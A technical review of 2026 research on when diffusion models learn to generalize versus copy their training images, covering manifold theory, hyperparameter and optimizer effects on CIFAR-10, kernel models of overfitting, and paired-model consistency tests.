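Several theoretical papers from 2026 claim more generally that a diffusion model can learn the overall shape of its data before it learns the finer detail of how the data are distributed. They assume that the data lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface, or manifold, inside a D-dimensional space. For a circle drawn on a sheet of paper, k = 1 and D = 2.

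At low noise, the population score at a point x near the surface is approximately

$$s(x,t) \approx -\frac{x - \text{Proj}(x)}{t} + \text{terms that stay bounded},$$

where Proj(x) is the nearest point on the surface and t is here the variance of the noise. The first term pulls x straight back to the surface. The remaining terms depend on the curvature of the surface and on where along it the data are dense or sparse. At a distance of 0.1 from the surface and t = 0.001, the pull has a strength of 100, while the other terms might be around 1. An error of 10 in the learned score would swamp the information about density but hardly change where the pull leads.

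Shen, Hsieh and He (2026), in *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models*, prove that such a coarse score is enough to produce new samples all over the surface. Their measure of success is coverage. A model covers the surface at scale δ if every patch of radius δ receives at least a fixed fraction of the probability it has in the true distribution. The n training points alone leave gaps of size about n^(−1/k). The model's samples achieve coverage at a scale of about

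$$n^{-\beta/4k},$$

where β measures how smooth the surface is. This is finer than the training points when β is above 4. With k = 10, β = 8 and n = 10,000, for example, the two scales are 0.40 and 0.16, leaving out constants and logarithms.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. The surface must be closed, without edges, and must not bend too sharply or come too close to itself. The density of the data on it must have upper and lower bounds, though it doesn't have to be smooth. The model must have learned the score accurately at high noise and at least coarsely at low noise. Most importantly, the low-noise score must come from a family of functions that each pull samples towards a smooth k-dimensional surface through the training points.

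That last assumption rules out copying in advance, because a score that reproduces a training point on the circle has to pull samples along the circle as well as back onto it, and no function in the family can pull them along it. Shen and colleagues call the choice of family arguably the most important restriction in their framework. They justify it with experiments in which the learned score lined up with the direction to the surface early in training, while the rate of copying stayed low.

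Those experiments are also Shen and colleagues' only evidence about the order of events during training, because their theorems concern the number of examples and the accuracy of the score, not training steps. A survey, *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), describes recent theory as showing that models learn geometric structure before densities. This is accurate if "before" means with less data, but it goes beyond what Shen and colleagues prove if it means earlier in training.

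Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis*, analyse training, but their procedure fixes the order of learning in advance. The first stage trains a network at low noise to find the surface, and the second freezes the result and fits the rest of the score. The analysis therefore does not show that ordinary training would follow the same order. For the first stage, it also uses the whole data distribution instead of a finite training set, so copying cannot arise there.

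The grammar is a useful check on these results, although the theorems do not apply to discrete strings, which do not form a smooth surface. The nearest equivalent of the surface is the set of valid strings. Models learned that set before they began to copy when n was above n*, as the geometric argument would suggest, but copied first when n was below n*. This does not contradict Shen and colleagues, whose theorem holds only when n exceeds a threshold that depends on the surface and on how unevenly the data cover it.

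## Batch size, learning rate and model size on CIFAR-10

The number of training images is often fixed, but a developer can choose the batch size, the learning rate and the size of the network, and these choices also affect when copying starts. In May 2026, Marion and Wu tested all four on CIFAR-10, starting from a default run and changing one setting at a time:

| Setting | Values | Default |
|---|---|---|
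| Training images (n) | 2,048; 4,096; 8,192; 16,384 | 2,048 |
| Parameters (millions) | 3; 8; 26; 93; 201 | 93 |
| Batch size | 16; 32; 64; 128 | 16 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001; 0.00005; 0.0001; 0.0004 | 0.0001 |

Every network was a U-Net that received the class of each image. Marion and Wu trained with Adam and used rectified flow, a version of diffusion that blends image and noise along a straight line. They averaged the parameters over roughly the last 10,000 steps, a common practice that Bonnaire and colleagues avoided. Marion and Wu's onset times mark the start of overfitting, and they tracked the share of copies separately with the SSCD test.

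For quality they used FID and the sliced Wasserstein distance. The second measure projects the Inception features of the generated and real images onto a line in a random direction u, sorts the projected values and compares them in order. In a common form,

$$\text{SW}^2 = \mathbb{E}_u\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(a^{u}_{(k)} - b^{u}_{(k)}\right)^2\right],$$

where a and b are the projected values for the N generated and N real images, and the bracketed subscript marks the k-th smallest. FID compares only means and covariances, whereas this distance compares the whole spread of values along each line.

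### Effects on onset, copying and quality

To compare runs, Marion and Wu plotted every curve against a normalized step,

$$T = \tau\cdot\frac{2048}{n}\cdot\frac{B}{16}\cdot\frac{\eta}{10^{-5}},$$

where B is the batch size and η the learning rate. Since the number of passes is τB/n, T is simply 128 times the number of passes at the lowest learning rate, and a larger multiple of it at higher ones. Runs that differ only in n or B therefore line up on this axis if they start to overfit after the same number of passes. They did line up for both n and B, but runs with different learning rates did not.

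| Change | Overfitting onset, in steps | Growth of copying afterwards | Best quality before the onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training images | Later, in proportion to n | Slower | Better |
| More parameters | Sooner | Not reported | Better |
| Larger batch | Sooner, in inverse proportion to B | About the same | Worse |
| Higher learning rate | Sooner, but less than proportionally | Little effect | Better |

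The third column describes growth along the normalized axis, so it shows that copying spread more slowly through larger training sets even after allowing for their later onset. This slower spread could also explain why models trained on medical scans copied a smaller share of the larger sets after the same number of passes over the data.

Larger networks overfitted sooner, as on faces, but Marion and Wu report only the direction of the effect on CIFAR-10. If the onset were inversely proportional to network width, as it was on faces, going from 3 to 201 million parameters would make it about eight times earlier. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* shows the same direction in two image models. The one with 109 million parameters was beginning to copy at 10,000 passes, and the one with 63 million was at that stage at 125,000. The comparison rests on four checkpoints,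 and the smaller model could have started to copy at any time between 10,000 and 125,000 passes, so the true ratio may be far smaller than 12.5-fold.

More parameters also improved the best quality a network reached before overfitting. A developer who can stop in time therefore benefits from a larger network, even though it leaves fewer steps in which to stop. More data also improves quality but delays the onset, so the ratio of parameters to images can't predict both quality and onset.

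Smaller batches reached better quality. They needed more steps to reach the onset of copying, but about the same number of passes over the training set. A higher learning rate also improved quality, and doubling it reduced the number of steps to the onset by less than half. The highest rate was close to the point at which training breaks down.

### FID falls, rises and falls again

In the default run, FID and the sliced distance fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. Marion and Wu had expected both to fall until the onset of copying and rise afterwards. For part of the run, the network had a low training loss but generated images that were, as a set, further from real ones than its earlier images.

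The pattern appeared whether they measured distance to training images or to test images. They argue that this rules out overfitting as the cause, since overfitting would make the two distances diverge. But the two distances barely differ even for a model that copies, so this is weak evidence against overfitting.

Another explanation they tested is that a network learns to remove heavy noise, which determines the overall layout of an image, before it learns to remove light noise, which determines the details. But when they split the losses by noise level, they found no meaningful pattern. Similar experiments on ImageNet showed no double descent, and the cause of the effect on CIFAR-10 remains unknown.

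Marion and Wu also noticed a double descent in the FID curves that Bonnaire and colleagues published for faces, most clearly at n = 1,024. If they are right, FID on faces did not stay flat after its first fall, contrary to what Bonnaire and colleagues report.

Double descent makes τ_gen harder to define. Quality may not be best at the step where FID first stops falling, and a later, lower FID may come from a model that copies. Marion and Wu avoid the second problem by comparing only the best distance each run reached before copying began.

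### Do steps or passes set the onset?

Comparing runs with different batch sizes suggests that copying begins after a fixed number of passes through the training set. If so, the onset depends on how often the network has seen each image, whereas Bonnaire and colleagues and Favero and colleagues both concluded that it depends on the number of training steps.

Experiments with a fixed batch size can't settle this, because the number of passes is then a fixed multiple of the number of steps per image. A rule in steps and a rule in passes are both special cases of

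$$\tau_{\text{mem}} \propto \frac{n}{B^{\alpha}}.$$

If the onset of copying depends on steps per image, α is 0 and batch size has no effect. If it depends on passes through the training set, α is 1 and doubling the batch halves the number of steps before copying begins. Two experiments can distinguish these cases: changing B at a fixed n, or using the whole training set in every batch. With B = n, the onset grows as n^(1−α), so it is proportional to n if α is 0 and does not change with n if α is 1.

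| Experiment | Change | Prediction if steps matter | Prediction if passes matter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, SGD, full batch | n from 128 to 512 | 4 times later | No change | Proportional to n |
| Two Gaussian clouds, SGD or Adam, full batch | n from 256 to 4,096 | 16 times later | No change | Proportional to n |
| Gaussian points, one hidden layer, n = 128 | B from 8 to 128 | No change | 16 times sooner | No change |
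| CIFAR-10, Adam | B from 16 to 128 | No change | 8 times sooner | Inversely proportional to B |

The first two rows come from Bonnaire and colleagues, who tracked actual copies. The third comes from Favero and colleagues and the last from Marion and Wu. Both of these groups used the split between the losses instead.

The results conflict, because the first three give α near 0 and the last gives α near 1. The kernel theory supports a value of 0, because in that theory an example's average weight per step does not depend on the batch size.

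### More passes mean more noise draws

The number of passes could also matter because it equals m, the number of noise draws per image. A network trained on only a few draws per image has a poor estimate of the average over noise that defines the empirical score. If copying required enough draws for a good estimate, the number of passes would determine when it begins.

Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) studied the case of finite m in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*. They gave every face a fixed set of m noise draws and trained U-Nets with 29,000 to 240 million parameters for 2 million steps. They also solved the random-feature model for any finite m, at the end of training.

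With m = 1 the task is ordinary regression. As the number of random features p increases, the test loss falls, rises to a peak at p = n, where the model can first fit its training data exactly, and then falls below its earlier minimum. Large models therefore fit their training data perfectly and still predict well. When m is 2 or more, the test loss still falls after the peak but levels off above its earlier minimum, because the model then approaches the empirical score instead of the population score.

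With m noise draws per image, the peak moves to p = nm, but the test loss starts to rise at p of about n for any m. More draws therefore don't change the model size at which overfitting begins. For U-Nets, the peak was roughly where the number of parameters equalled n × m × d, where d is the number of pixels. Urfin and colleagues estimate that standard CIFAR-10 training uses about 2,000 draws per image. With that many draws, 2,048 faces of 1,024 pixels would put the peak at about 4 billion parameters, far more than the networks in these experiments had.

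This double descent shares only its shape with the one that Marion and Wu saw, which occurred in FID during a single run and did not appear in the test loss.

A shortage of noise draws does not seem to explain why the number of passes mattered on CIFAR-10. Partial copying of the empirical score already appears at moderate m, and Urfin and colleagues found in their work on tangent kernels that the time needed for memorization does not depend on m once m exceeds 1. But both results come from calculations that leave out the randomness of small batches. The first describes the end of training, and the second uses infinitely small steps.

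Extra draws improve quality when training stops in time. In U-Nets trained on 16,384 faces and stopped early, Urfin and colleagues found that FID dropped quickly as m rose and then levelled off. When they stopped each network at its lowest test loss, larger networks reached lower losses, consistent with the better quality of larger networks on CIFAR-10. FID still went up and down as network size increased.

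### What could reconcile the batch-size results

The optimizer is one possible explanation. Adam divides the average gradient for each parameter by the typical size of recent gradients. With small batches, most of that size is random variation, which shrinks as 1/√B, where B is the batch size. Adam's speed along the consistent part of the gradient therefore grows roughly as √B. SGD does not do this division, so at a small learning rate its average speed does not depend on the batch size.

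By this rough argument, raising the batch size from 16 to 128 would make the onset 2.8 times earlier with Adam, whereas Marion and Wu's result implies 8 times earlier. The effect should also fade once the batch is large enough for the consistent part of the gradient to dominate. That would fit the full-batch Adam runs on Gaussian clouds, where the onset was proportional to n, but the argument leaves much of the CIFAR-10 result unexplained.

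The experiments also cover different ranges of batch size relative to the training set. Favero and colleagues used batches of 6 to 100 per cent of their 128 points, whereas Marion and Wu used batches of 0.8 to 6 per cent of 2,048 images. Both groups could be right within their own range if the onset comes sooner as batches grow from a very small share of the data, but stops changing once they are large.

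The networks and tasks also differ. Favero and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer at a single noise level. A U-Net has to learn every noise level, but a batch of 16 images contains only 16 of them, and few of those may be levels that determine whether the network copies. The part of the gradient that leads to copying therefore varies much more from step to step.

Imprecise measurement could also explain some of the gap. Marion and Wu judged the effect of batch size by whether the curves lined up, without fitting an exponent, and they estimated the training loss from a single batch. If α were 0.8, the curves would be out of line by a factor of only 1.5 across their range of batch sizes. If α were 0.5, as we might expect from the argument about Adam, they would be out of line by a factor of 2.8, which would be hard to miss. Parameter averaging is unlikely to be a cause, because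 it delays every run by a similar number of steps and so would weaken the effect of batch size.

To test whether the onset depends on training steps or on passes through the data, one could train the same U-Net on the same 2,048 images with batches of 16, 128 and 2,048, first with SGD and then with Adam, keeping each optimizer's learning rate fixed. One would record when copies appear rather than when the losses split, since the two may happen at different times. If steps matter, copies should appear after the same number of steps for all three batches. If passes matter, the full batch should produce copies in 128 times fewer steps than the batch of 16. Repeating the runs with 8,192 images would show whether any levelling-off depends on the size of the batch or on its share of the training set. Until then, developers should allow for an earlier onset if they increase the batch size, but should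 not count on a later one if they reduce it.

### Adam, SGD and Muon

Adam brought both τ_gen and τ_mem forward on the Gaussian clouds, but much of that speed-up may be due to the learning rates. Favero and colleagues compared the two optimizers on 2,048 strings from an artificial grammar, giving each the largest learning rate at which it trained reliably. The copy fractions rose at almost the same step. Adam therefore doesn't bring copying forward by a fixed factor.

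Because the onset stayed proportional to n with Adam, Bonnaire and colleagues concluded that the two separate times, and how they scale with n, are a basic property of the loss. Results with a newer optimizer, Muon, cast doubt on this. Muon reshapes each update to a weight matrix so that it has about the same size in every direction. Wang, Wang and Cai (*Controlling Polar Exposure to Delay Memorization in Diffusion Models*, 2026) compared it with SGD and with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. They trained a U-Net with 6.5 million parameters on CIFAR-10 five times per optimizer, and defined the onset of copying as the point where copies reached 5 per cent.

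| Training images | Optimizer | Steps to FID target | Steps to 5% copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | SGD | 16,000 | None by 200,000 |
| 2,000 | AdamW | 14,000 | 124,000 |
| 2,000 | Muon | 8,000 | 28,000 |
| 10,000 | SGD | 18,000 | None by 400,000 |
| 10,000 | AdamW | 14,000 | None by 400,000 |
| 10,000 | Muon | 12,000 | 96,000 |

(The FID target was 88.0 for the smaller set and 64.9 for the larger one, so the times to reach it are comparable only between optimizers.)

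With 2,000 images, Muon reached the target in half the time SGD needed, but it started copying only 20,000 steps later, compared with 110,000 for AdamW. With five times as many images, Muon took only 3.4 times as many steps to start copying. The onset therefore grew roughly as n^0.77, where n is the number of training images, though this exponent comes from only two training set sizes. AdamW's result is compatible with an onset proportional to n, which would put its onset for 10,000 images at 620,000 steps, after the end of the run.

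The difference is clearer in a random-feature model. With 64 dimensions, Wang, Wang and Cai found exponents of 1.00 and 1.05 at two noise levels for ordinary gradient descent, but 0.20 and 0.18 for Muon. With 16 dimensions, Muon's exponents were 0.60 and 0.65. Muon moves at roughly the same speed in every direction, including the small-eigenvalue directions that gradient descent learns late, and so removes much of the delay.

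The proportional law therefore depends on the optimizer as well as on the data. Wang, Wang and Cai also tested a remedy, starting with Muon and moving gradually to ordinary momentum updates once the samples reach the FID target. With 2,000 images, this kept Muon's early gain in quality and postponed the 5 per cent point from 28,000 to about 174,000 steps.

### Why a high learning rate can prevent copying

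So far, the learning rate has affected only how soon overfitting starts. Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025) argue in *Taking a Big Step* that a high enough rate can prevent a network from ever converging to the copying solution.

Near a minimum of the loss, consider a direction with curvature λ. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error in that direction by 1 − ηλ. The error shrinks only if

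$$\lambda < \frac{2}{\eta}.$$

If the curvature of the loss at a minimum is 150, a learning rate of 0.01 multiplies the error by −0.5 at each step, so the error alternates in sign but shrinks. A learning rate of 0.02 multiplies it by −2, so it grows. Training can therefore settle only where the curvature is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The minimum that reproduces the training set tends to be very sharp, because the empirical score changes abruptly between training points at low noise. A high learning rate prevents training from settling there, so it has to end in a flatter region where the learned score is smoother.

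When Wu and colleagues lowered the learning rate in one-dimensional experiments with SGD, the learned score moved closer to the empirical score. Training at higher rates also ended in regions with lower maximum curvature, as their argument requires. The researchers also trained a two-layer network on ten points in a plane. These experiments test the mechanism directly, but they are tiny compared with training on images.

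On CIFAR-10, Marion and Wu found a weaker effect. Even the highest learning rate, which was close to making training unstable, delayed the onset on the normalized axis but did not prevent it. The improvement in quality also came before the onset, whereas the stability argument describes only where training ends. Their use of Adam complicates the comparison because Adam rescales the gradient, so the simple limit of 2/η no longer applies.

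*A dynamical systems view of training generative models and the memorization phenomenon* (2026) instead proposes that large steps discourage copying because they make training noisier. Small batches also make training noisier, so by this account they should slow copying too. On CIFAR-10, however, copying grew at about the same rate per pass for every batch size, which is evidence against noise as the main cause. The stability argument applies even without noise, when every step uses the exact gradient.

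Developers often lower the learning rate towards the end of training. If the stability argument holds in large networks, this would raise the limit on curvature and make sharper solutions that copy training images reachable again.

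## A kernel model that overfits long before it copies

Favero and colleagues and Marion and Wu both treat the step at which the training and test losses split as the start of copying. This does little harm for face images, because copies appeared a consistent lag after the split. In August 2026, Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues solved a model in which the lag is longer than any possible training run. The model's training loss falls almost to zero, but it still produces no copies.

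Their analysis separates overfitting, memorization and the failure to generalize, which the literature often treats as one. A model overfits, in their sense, when its training loss vanishes, which is a much stronger condition than the training and test losses diverging. It memorizes when its samples collapse onto the training examples, and it fails to generalize when its samples do not follow the distribution the data came from. In their model, overfitting and the failure to generalize happen at nearly the same time, and memorization happens far later.

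### A linear map with a bump at every example

The model is kernel regression, which describes very wide networks in the lazy regime. The kernel depends only on the overlap of its two inputs, x·y/d, where d is the number of coordinates:

$$K(x,y) = h\!\left(\frac{x\cdot y}{d}\right).$$

The function h passes through zero with slope 1. The training set size n grows in proportion to d, and each noise level has its own model. Training follows the exact average over noise in infinitely small steps, so here the training time τ is the number of steps times the learning rate. The kernel allows copying, because with unlimited time it can fit the empirical score exactly.

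In many dimensions, two unrelated examples are almost at right angles. If every coordinate has variance 1, their overlap is only about 1/√d, whereas two noisy versions of the same example overlap by q = e^{-2t}. Near zero, h is practically a straight line. Its curvature therefore matters only between noisy versions of the same example, where it adds a term of strength

$$\delta_n = \frac{h(q)-q}{n}.$$

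One of the simulated kernels has h(x) = x + x⁴/12. At t = 0.2, two noisy versions of the same example overlap by 0.67, so the x⁴/12 term adds 0.017 to h. With d = 120, unrelated examples overlap by about 0.09, so the term adds only 0.000006.

A trained model therefore consists of a linear map that applies everywhere and n bumps, one around each training example. Each bump shifts the output by a constant for noisy versions of its own example and does almost nothing elsewhere.

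### Three phases of training

These two parts are enough to bring the training loss to zero. A noisy input is u = e^{-t}xᵢ + √Δₜ ξ, and the model has to predict −ξ. Rearranging gives

$$-\xi = -\frac{u}{\sqrt{\Delta_t}} + \frac{e^{-t}x_i}{\sqrt{\Delta_t}} .$$

The first term is a linear map of the input, and the second is a constant for each training example, which a bump provides. The linear map that completes the fit treats the whole input as noise and contains no information about the data.

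Training takes a detour before it gets there. In a direction where the data have variance λ, the two parts settle after times of about

$$\frac{d}{e^{-2t}\lambda+\Delta_t} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{e^{-2t}\lambda+\Delta_t}{\Delta_t\,\delta_n}.$$

For the kernel above with d = 120, n = 240, t = 0.2 and λ = 1, these times are 120 and about 43,000. The second time is proportional to n, as in the other solvable models.

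In the first phase, at times of order d, the linear map fits the covariance of the data, starting with the directions of largest variance. The test loss is lowest in this phase. Then the bumps begin to grow, the linear map drifts towards −u/√Δₜ, and the model loses the covariance it had learned.

The second phase covers times that are higher powers of d. The training loss shrinks at least as fast as d/τ, up to small corrections, while the test loss stays flat. A new example x has no bump, so the prediction is off by e^{-t}x/√Δₜ. With unit variance, the test loss is therefore e^{-2t}/Δₜ per coordinate.

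The third phase, in which the model reaches the empirical score and copies, begins only at times longer than any fixed power of d. For d = 1,000, the theorem for the second phase still applies at a training time of d⁵, or 10¹⁵. At the end of the third phase, the model treats a noisy version of a new example x as if it came from the nearest training example xⱼ, so its error is e^{-t}(x − xⱼ)/√Δₜ. Since x and xⱼ are nearly at right angles, this error doubles the test loss.

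For Gaussian data with unit variance in many dimensions, the formulas give these test losses:

| Diffusion time t | Population score | Overfitted, no copies | Empirical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 50 | 99 |

A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1. At t = 1, overfitting is nearly harmless, but at low noise the overfitted model does far worse than this on new data.

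(The result about the endpoint comes with a proviso. As training time goes to infinity, the predictions can blow up on rare inputs, so Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues add a step that projects each denoised prediction back onto a region containing the training examples.)

### Why sampling misses the bumps

The training loss measures the model's error only on noisy versions of training examples. A sampler starts from pure noise, which is nearly orthogonal to every training example. The linear map does not favour any single example, and each bump affects only inputs that already overlap strongly with its own example, so nothing steers the sampler towards a training example.

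Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove that the overlap with every training example stays at about 1/√d along the whole trajectory. With d and n both 1,024, a typical overlap would be 0.03, and the largest of the 1,024 would be about 0.1. The theorem assumes that the curved part of h has no terms of lower order than x⁵. A curved part proportional to x⁵ is about 13,000 times smaller at an overlap of 0.1 than at 0.67.

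The dimension also determines how different pure noise is from a noisy training example. At t = 3, a noisy image keeps 5 per cent of its original strength. For a 512-by-512 colour image, that remainder is about 44 times the standard deviation of the noise along the image's direction, so a draw of pure noise would never be mistaken for a noisy version of the image. For a 32-by-32 grey image, it is only 1.6 times the standard deviation. The theorem lets d grow while the sampler's starting noise level stays fixed, which suits the 512-by-512 image much better than the 32-by-32 one.

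In the kernel experiment on faces by Urfin and colleagues, trajectories did start near the fitted inputs. When they kept all the kernel's directions, the trajectories in their example ended on training images. This is what we would expect if the bumps can capture a trajectory but most trajectories never come close enough.

The proof about samples covers a shorter period of training than the proof about losses. It holds for training times up to just short of d^{7/6}, which is about 3d for d = 1,000 and 10d for d = 1,000,000, ignoring constants. The training loss already tends to zero in this range as d goes to infinity. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues expect the result about samples to hold throughout the second phase, but they have not proved it.

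### New samples, but only Gaussian ones

If the model acts as the linear map everywhere the sampler goes, the score is linear and the sampler turns Gaussian noise into Gaussian samples. The output then depends on the training data only through their mean and covariance. Such a model trained on faces would generate the same images as one trained on Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance.

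Overfitting makes this worse. The map −u/√Δₜ corresponds to the exact score of a dataset in which every example is zero. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues derive an equation for the covariance of the samples, which implies that a model that had overfitted completely at every noise level would output the average example plus a little leftover noise. They describe generation in this model as allowing a form of benign overfitting. That description fits the bumps, which do no harm, but not the linear map that comes with them.

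The loss of generalization is not specific to kernel models. In *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*, Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026) prove that, for any network, the learned score cannot be close to both the empirical and the population score unless n grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension of the data. In the example of two training points on a line, the empirical score at one position was 50 and the population score was practically zero, so any learned value is at least 25 away from one of them. Their theorem also shows that, under the same conditions, a model with a very small training error cannot generate a distribution close to the true one. Overfitting therefore harms generalization whether or not the model copies its training data.

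Even the test loss is an imperfect measure of sample quality. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues simulated Gaussian data with d = 720 and n = 800, and compared three rules for how long to train at each noise level. When the sampler stopped slightly early, the rule that minimized the test loss at every noise level did not give the distribution closest to the true one, though the difference was small.

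### Real networks copy much sooner

U-Nets trained on faces did produce copies, at about the same multiple of the overfitting onset for every n. If they followed this theory, nobody would have seen those copies. Farghly and colleagues trained U-Nets of increasing width on a subset of CIFAR-10 until they converged. The narrowest gave poor images, wider ones gave new images, and the widest reproduced the training set, so any period in which the widest networks overfit without copying ended before they converged.

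A likely reason is that the theory assumes the data's variance is spread over a number of directions comparable to d, with none dominating, whereas in photographs a few broad patterns account for much of the variance. If 20 directions carried nearly all of it equally, two unrelated images would overlap by about 0.22 instead of 0.03. An image would overlap far more with the closest of a thousand training images, enough to bring the bumps within reach.

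The network matters too. A convolutional network works on patches, and a patch has far fewer dimensions than an image, so a sample can come close to part of a training image without resembling the whole. Real networks also change their features during training. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues name architecture, feature learning and low-dimensional data as ways to produce non-Gaussian samples. All three could plausibly make copying start earlier, but the paper's analysis can't show which matters most.

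Training a separate model for each noise level is a further simplification. Farghly and colleagues trained a single U-Net on a range of noise levels starting at t = 0.1, without giving it the noise level as an input. As they widened the range, the training error at t = 0.1 rose, while the test error first fell and then rose. Sharing one network across noise levels therefore restrains overfitting and, up to a point, improves generalization. The experiment does not measure how sharing affects the lag before copying.

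So the kernel model is good evidence that overfitting and copying are different events with different causes, but it doesn't reliably show how far apart they are in an image model.

### Image models that overfit and still produce new images

According to Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues, the most striking sign that real models also overfit without copying comes from *Diffusion Models Memorize in Training — and Generalize in Inference* (Kaiser and Kollmann, 2026). Kaiser and Kollmann tested EDM models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and the newer EDM2 models on ImageNet. They added noise to training and held-out images, had the models reconstruct them, and measured the percentage by which the mean squared error on held-out images exceeded that on training images. This gap was larger with longer training, larger networks and smaller datasets. At intermediate noise levels, the error on held-out images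 eventually rose while the error on training images kept falling, which is overfitting in the ordinary sense.

In the kernel theory, overfitting is also fastest at intermediate noise. The bumps grow at a rate proportional to Δₜ(h(q) − q), which is small at low noise because Δₜ is small and at high noise because q is small. For the kernel with the x⁴/12 term, the rate peaks at t = 0.11, where it is more than four times the rate at t = 0.01 and about 280 times the rate at t = 1.

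Kaiser and Kollmann then tested whether the samples showed the same bias towards the training set, using a version of FID with features from DINOv2, a more recent image network than Inception-v3. When the model started from noisy training images, its output was closer to the training set than to the held-out set, and this gap grew steadily as training went on. When it started from points on its own sampling trajectories, at a similar noise level, the gap levelled off, and its predictions were less similar, on average, to their nearest training images. The explanation resembles the one in the kernel model. Noisy versions of a training image lie in a thin shell around it, and sampling trajectories mostly stay off these shells.

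What keeps them off is less clear. Kaiser and Kollmann point to the model's own error, which they imitate by blurring each training point with a random shift of size δ. The best guess at the clean point becomes

$$\hat y_\delta(x,\sigma) = \frac{\delta^2 x + \sigma^2\,\hat y(x,\tilde\sigma)}{\tilde\sigma^2}, \qquad \tilde\sigma^2=\sigma^2+\delta^2,$$

where σ is the noise level and ŷ is the best guess without the blur. With training points at −1 and +1, x = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, a blur of 0.3 changes the guess from 1 to 0.55, so the model leaves the point almost where it was. On this account, a less accurate model copies less because it pulls samples less sharply. In the kernel model, samples avoid copying even when the fit at the training points is nearly perfect.

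These results do not establish a long phase of overfitting without copying. The main experiments report distances between sets of images and average similarities, neither of which would reveal a small share of exact copies. The models also trained on large datasets, for which the proportional law predicts that copying starts late. They may have been in the ordinary lag that Bonnaire and colleagues saw with face images, and might have copied after enough further training. To distinguish that lag from a long phase without copying, one would have to continue such a run well past the split and count copies.

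### When the split between the losses is a fair proxy

The split is a fair proxy for comparing training set sizes within one set-up, provided someone has checked that the onset of copying grows with n at the same rate. On faces it did. The split is a much weaker guide across image sizes, architectures or kinds of data, because the kernel model shows that the ratio of the two onsets can depend enormously on the dimension and on how the data vary. The error in that model is at least in the safe direction, since someone who stops at the split, long before copying starts, loses some quality but releases no copies.

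A very low training loss is not proof of copying either. Urfin and colleagues computed the loss of U-Nets on their training faces with fresh noise, which measures, up to a constant, how far the learned score is from the empirical score. The loss was very small for the largest networks, from which Urfin and colleagues infer partial memorization. But this loss only tests the score near the training faces, where an overfitted kernel model that never copies would also have a low loss. In the kernel theory, the test loss distinguishes overfitting from copying, because it rises to one plateau when the model overfits and to another, twice as high, when it copies. The factor would probably be smaller than two in an image model, because photographs are not at right angles to one another.

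A low training loss does force copying when every training image has its own prompt. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features*, study this case, which approximates text-to-image training, where few captions repeat. Given its own prompt yᵢ, the only training image is xᵢ, and the empirical score simply points to it. If the sampler starts from the right noise distribution, then

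$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(P^{\text{emp}}_{t_0}(\cdot\,|\,y_i)\,\big\|\,\hat P_{t_0}(\cdot\,|\,y_i)\right) \le d\int_{t_0}^{T}\frac{L_t}{\Delta_t}\,dt,$$

where the left side measures how far the samples for the training prompts are from slightly noisy copies, L_t is the training loss per coordinate, and sampling runs from T down to t₀. The prompt identifies the training image from the first step, so the sampler doesn't have to come across it by chance.

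The bound is informative only when the loss is very low. With d = 1,024, t₀ = 0.01 and T = 3, a loss of 0.001 at every noise level gives a bound of about 5, which is too weak to rule anything out. A loss of 0.00001 gives 0.05, which means that on average at least 84 per cent of samples must be noisy copies. The split between the losses appears long before the loss falls to values this low.

Kim and Lee also trained U-Nets to enlarge small CelebA faces to 32 by 32 pixels. Given an 8-by-8 version of a training face, the model reproduced that face, but for an unseen face it produced new images that fitted the prompt and were nearly identical to one another. With 2-by-2 prompts, the samples were varied for both training and unseen faces. A copy fraction measured only on new prompts could therefore be zero while the model copies on its training prompts. Some of the closeness to the training face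 is legitimate, though, because a detailed prompt leaves little room for variety.

The proxy can also miss copying, because some causes of copying do not involve training. Kaiser and Kollmann applied guidance, which changes how the sampler uses a finished model. A moderate amount improved the overall quality score but also moved the samples closer to the training set relative to the held-out set, while the peak gap in reconstruction error hardly changed. A developer who monitors only the losses would miss this effect, so any check for copies has to use the sampler settings that the model will run with.

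## Pairs of models trained on different faces

The distance test misses samples that training has pulled only partway towards a training image. To detect this weaker dependence, researchers train two copies of the same network on non-overlapping sets of images, start both models from the same noise and compare the results. The generated images should match if both models have learned the population score, and differ if each relies on its own training examples.

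### What agreement between two models means

Kadkhodaie and colleagues introduced this comparison in 2023, using sets of faces with duplicates removed. Two models, each trained on a different set of 100,000 faces, generated nearly identical images that did not resemble any face in either set.

The usual measure is the cosine distance between the two images x and y,

$$D = 1 - \frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}.$$

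Suppose the two models' images have one part in common, each image also has a part of its own, and these three parts are uncorrelated. If its own part makes up a fraction f of each image's squared length, the cosine distance between the images is f. A distance of 0.1 then means that a tenth of the variation in each image depends on which model generated it.

Agreement doesn't prove that the models are right, because both could make the same mistake. They could also agree on little more than the broad features of the data. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) trained networks on two separate sets of 30,000 faces and calculated what a purely linear model would generate from each set's mean and covariance. The linear predictions were almost the same for both sets and looked similar to the networks' images. When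 they split the data so that the two sets had different means or variances, the networks agreed much less. In their theory, two models need more training data to agree on fine details than on broad patterns.

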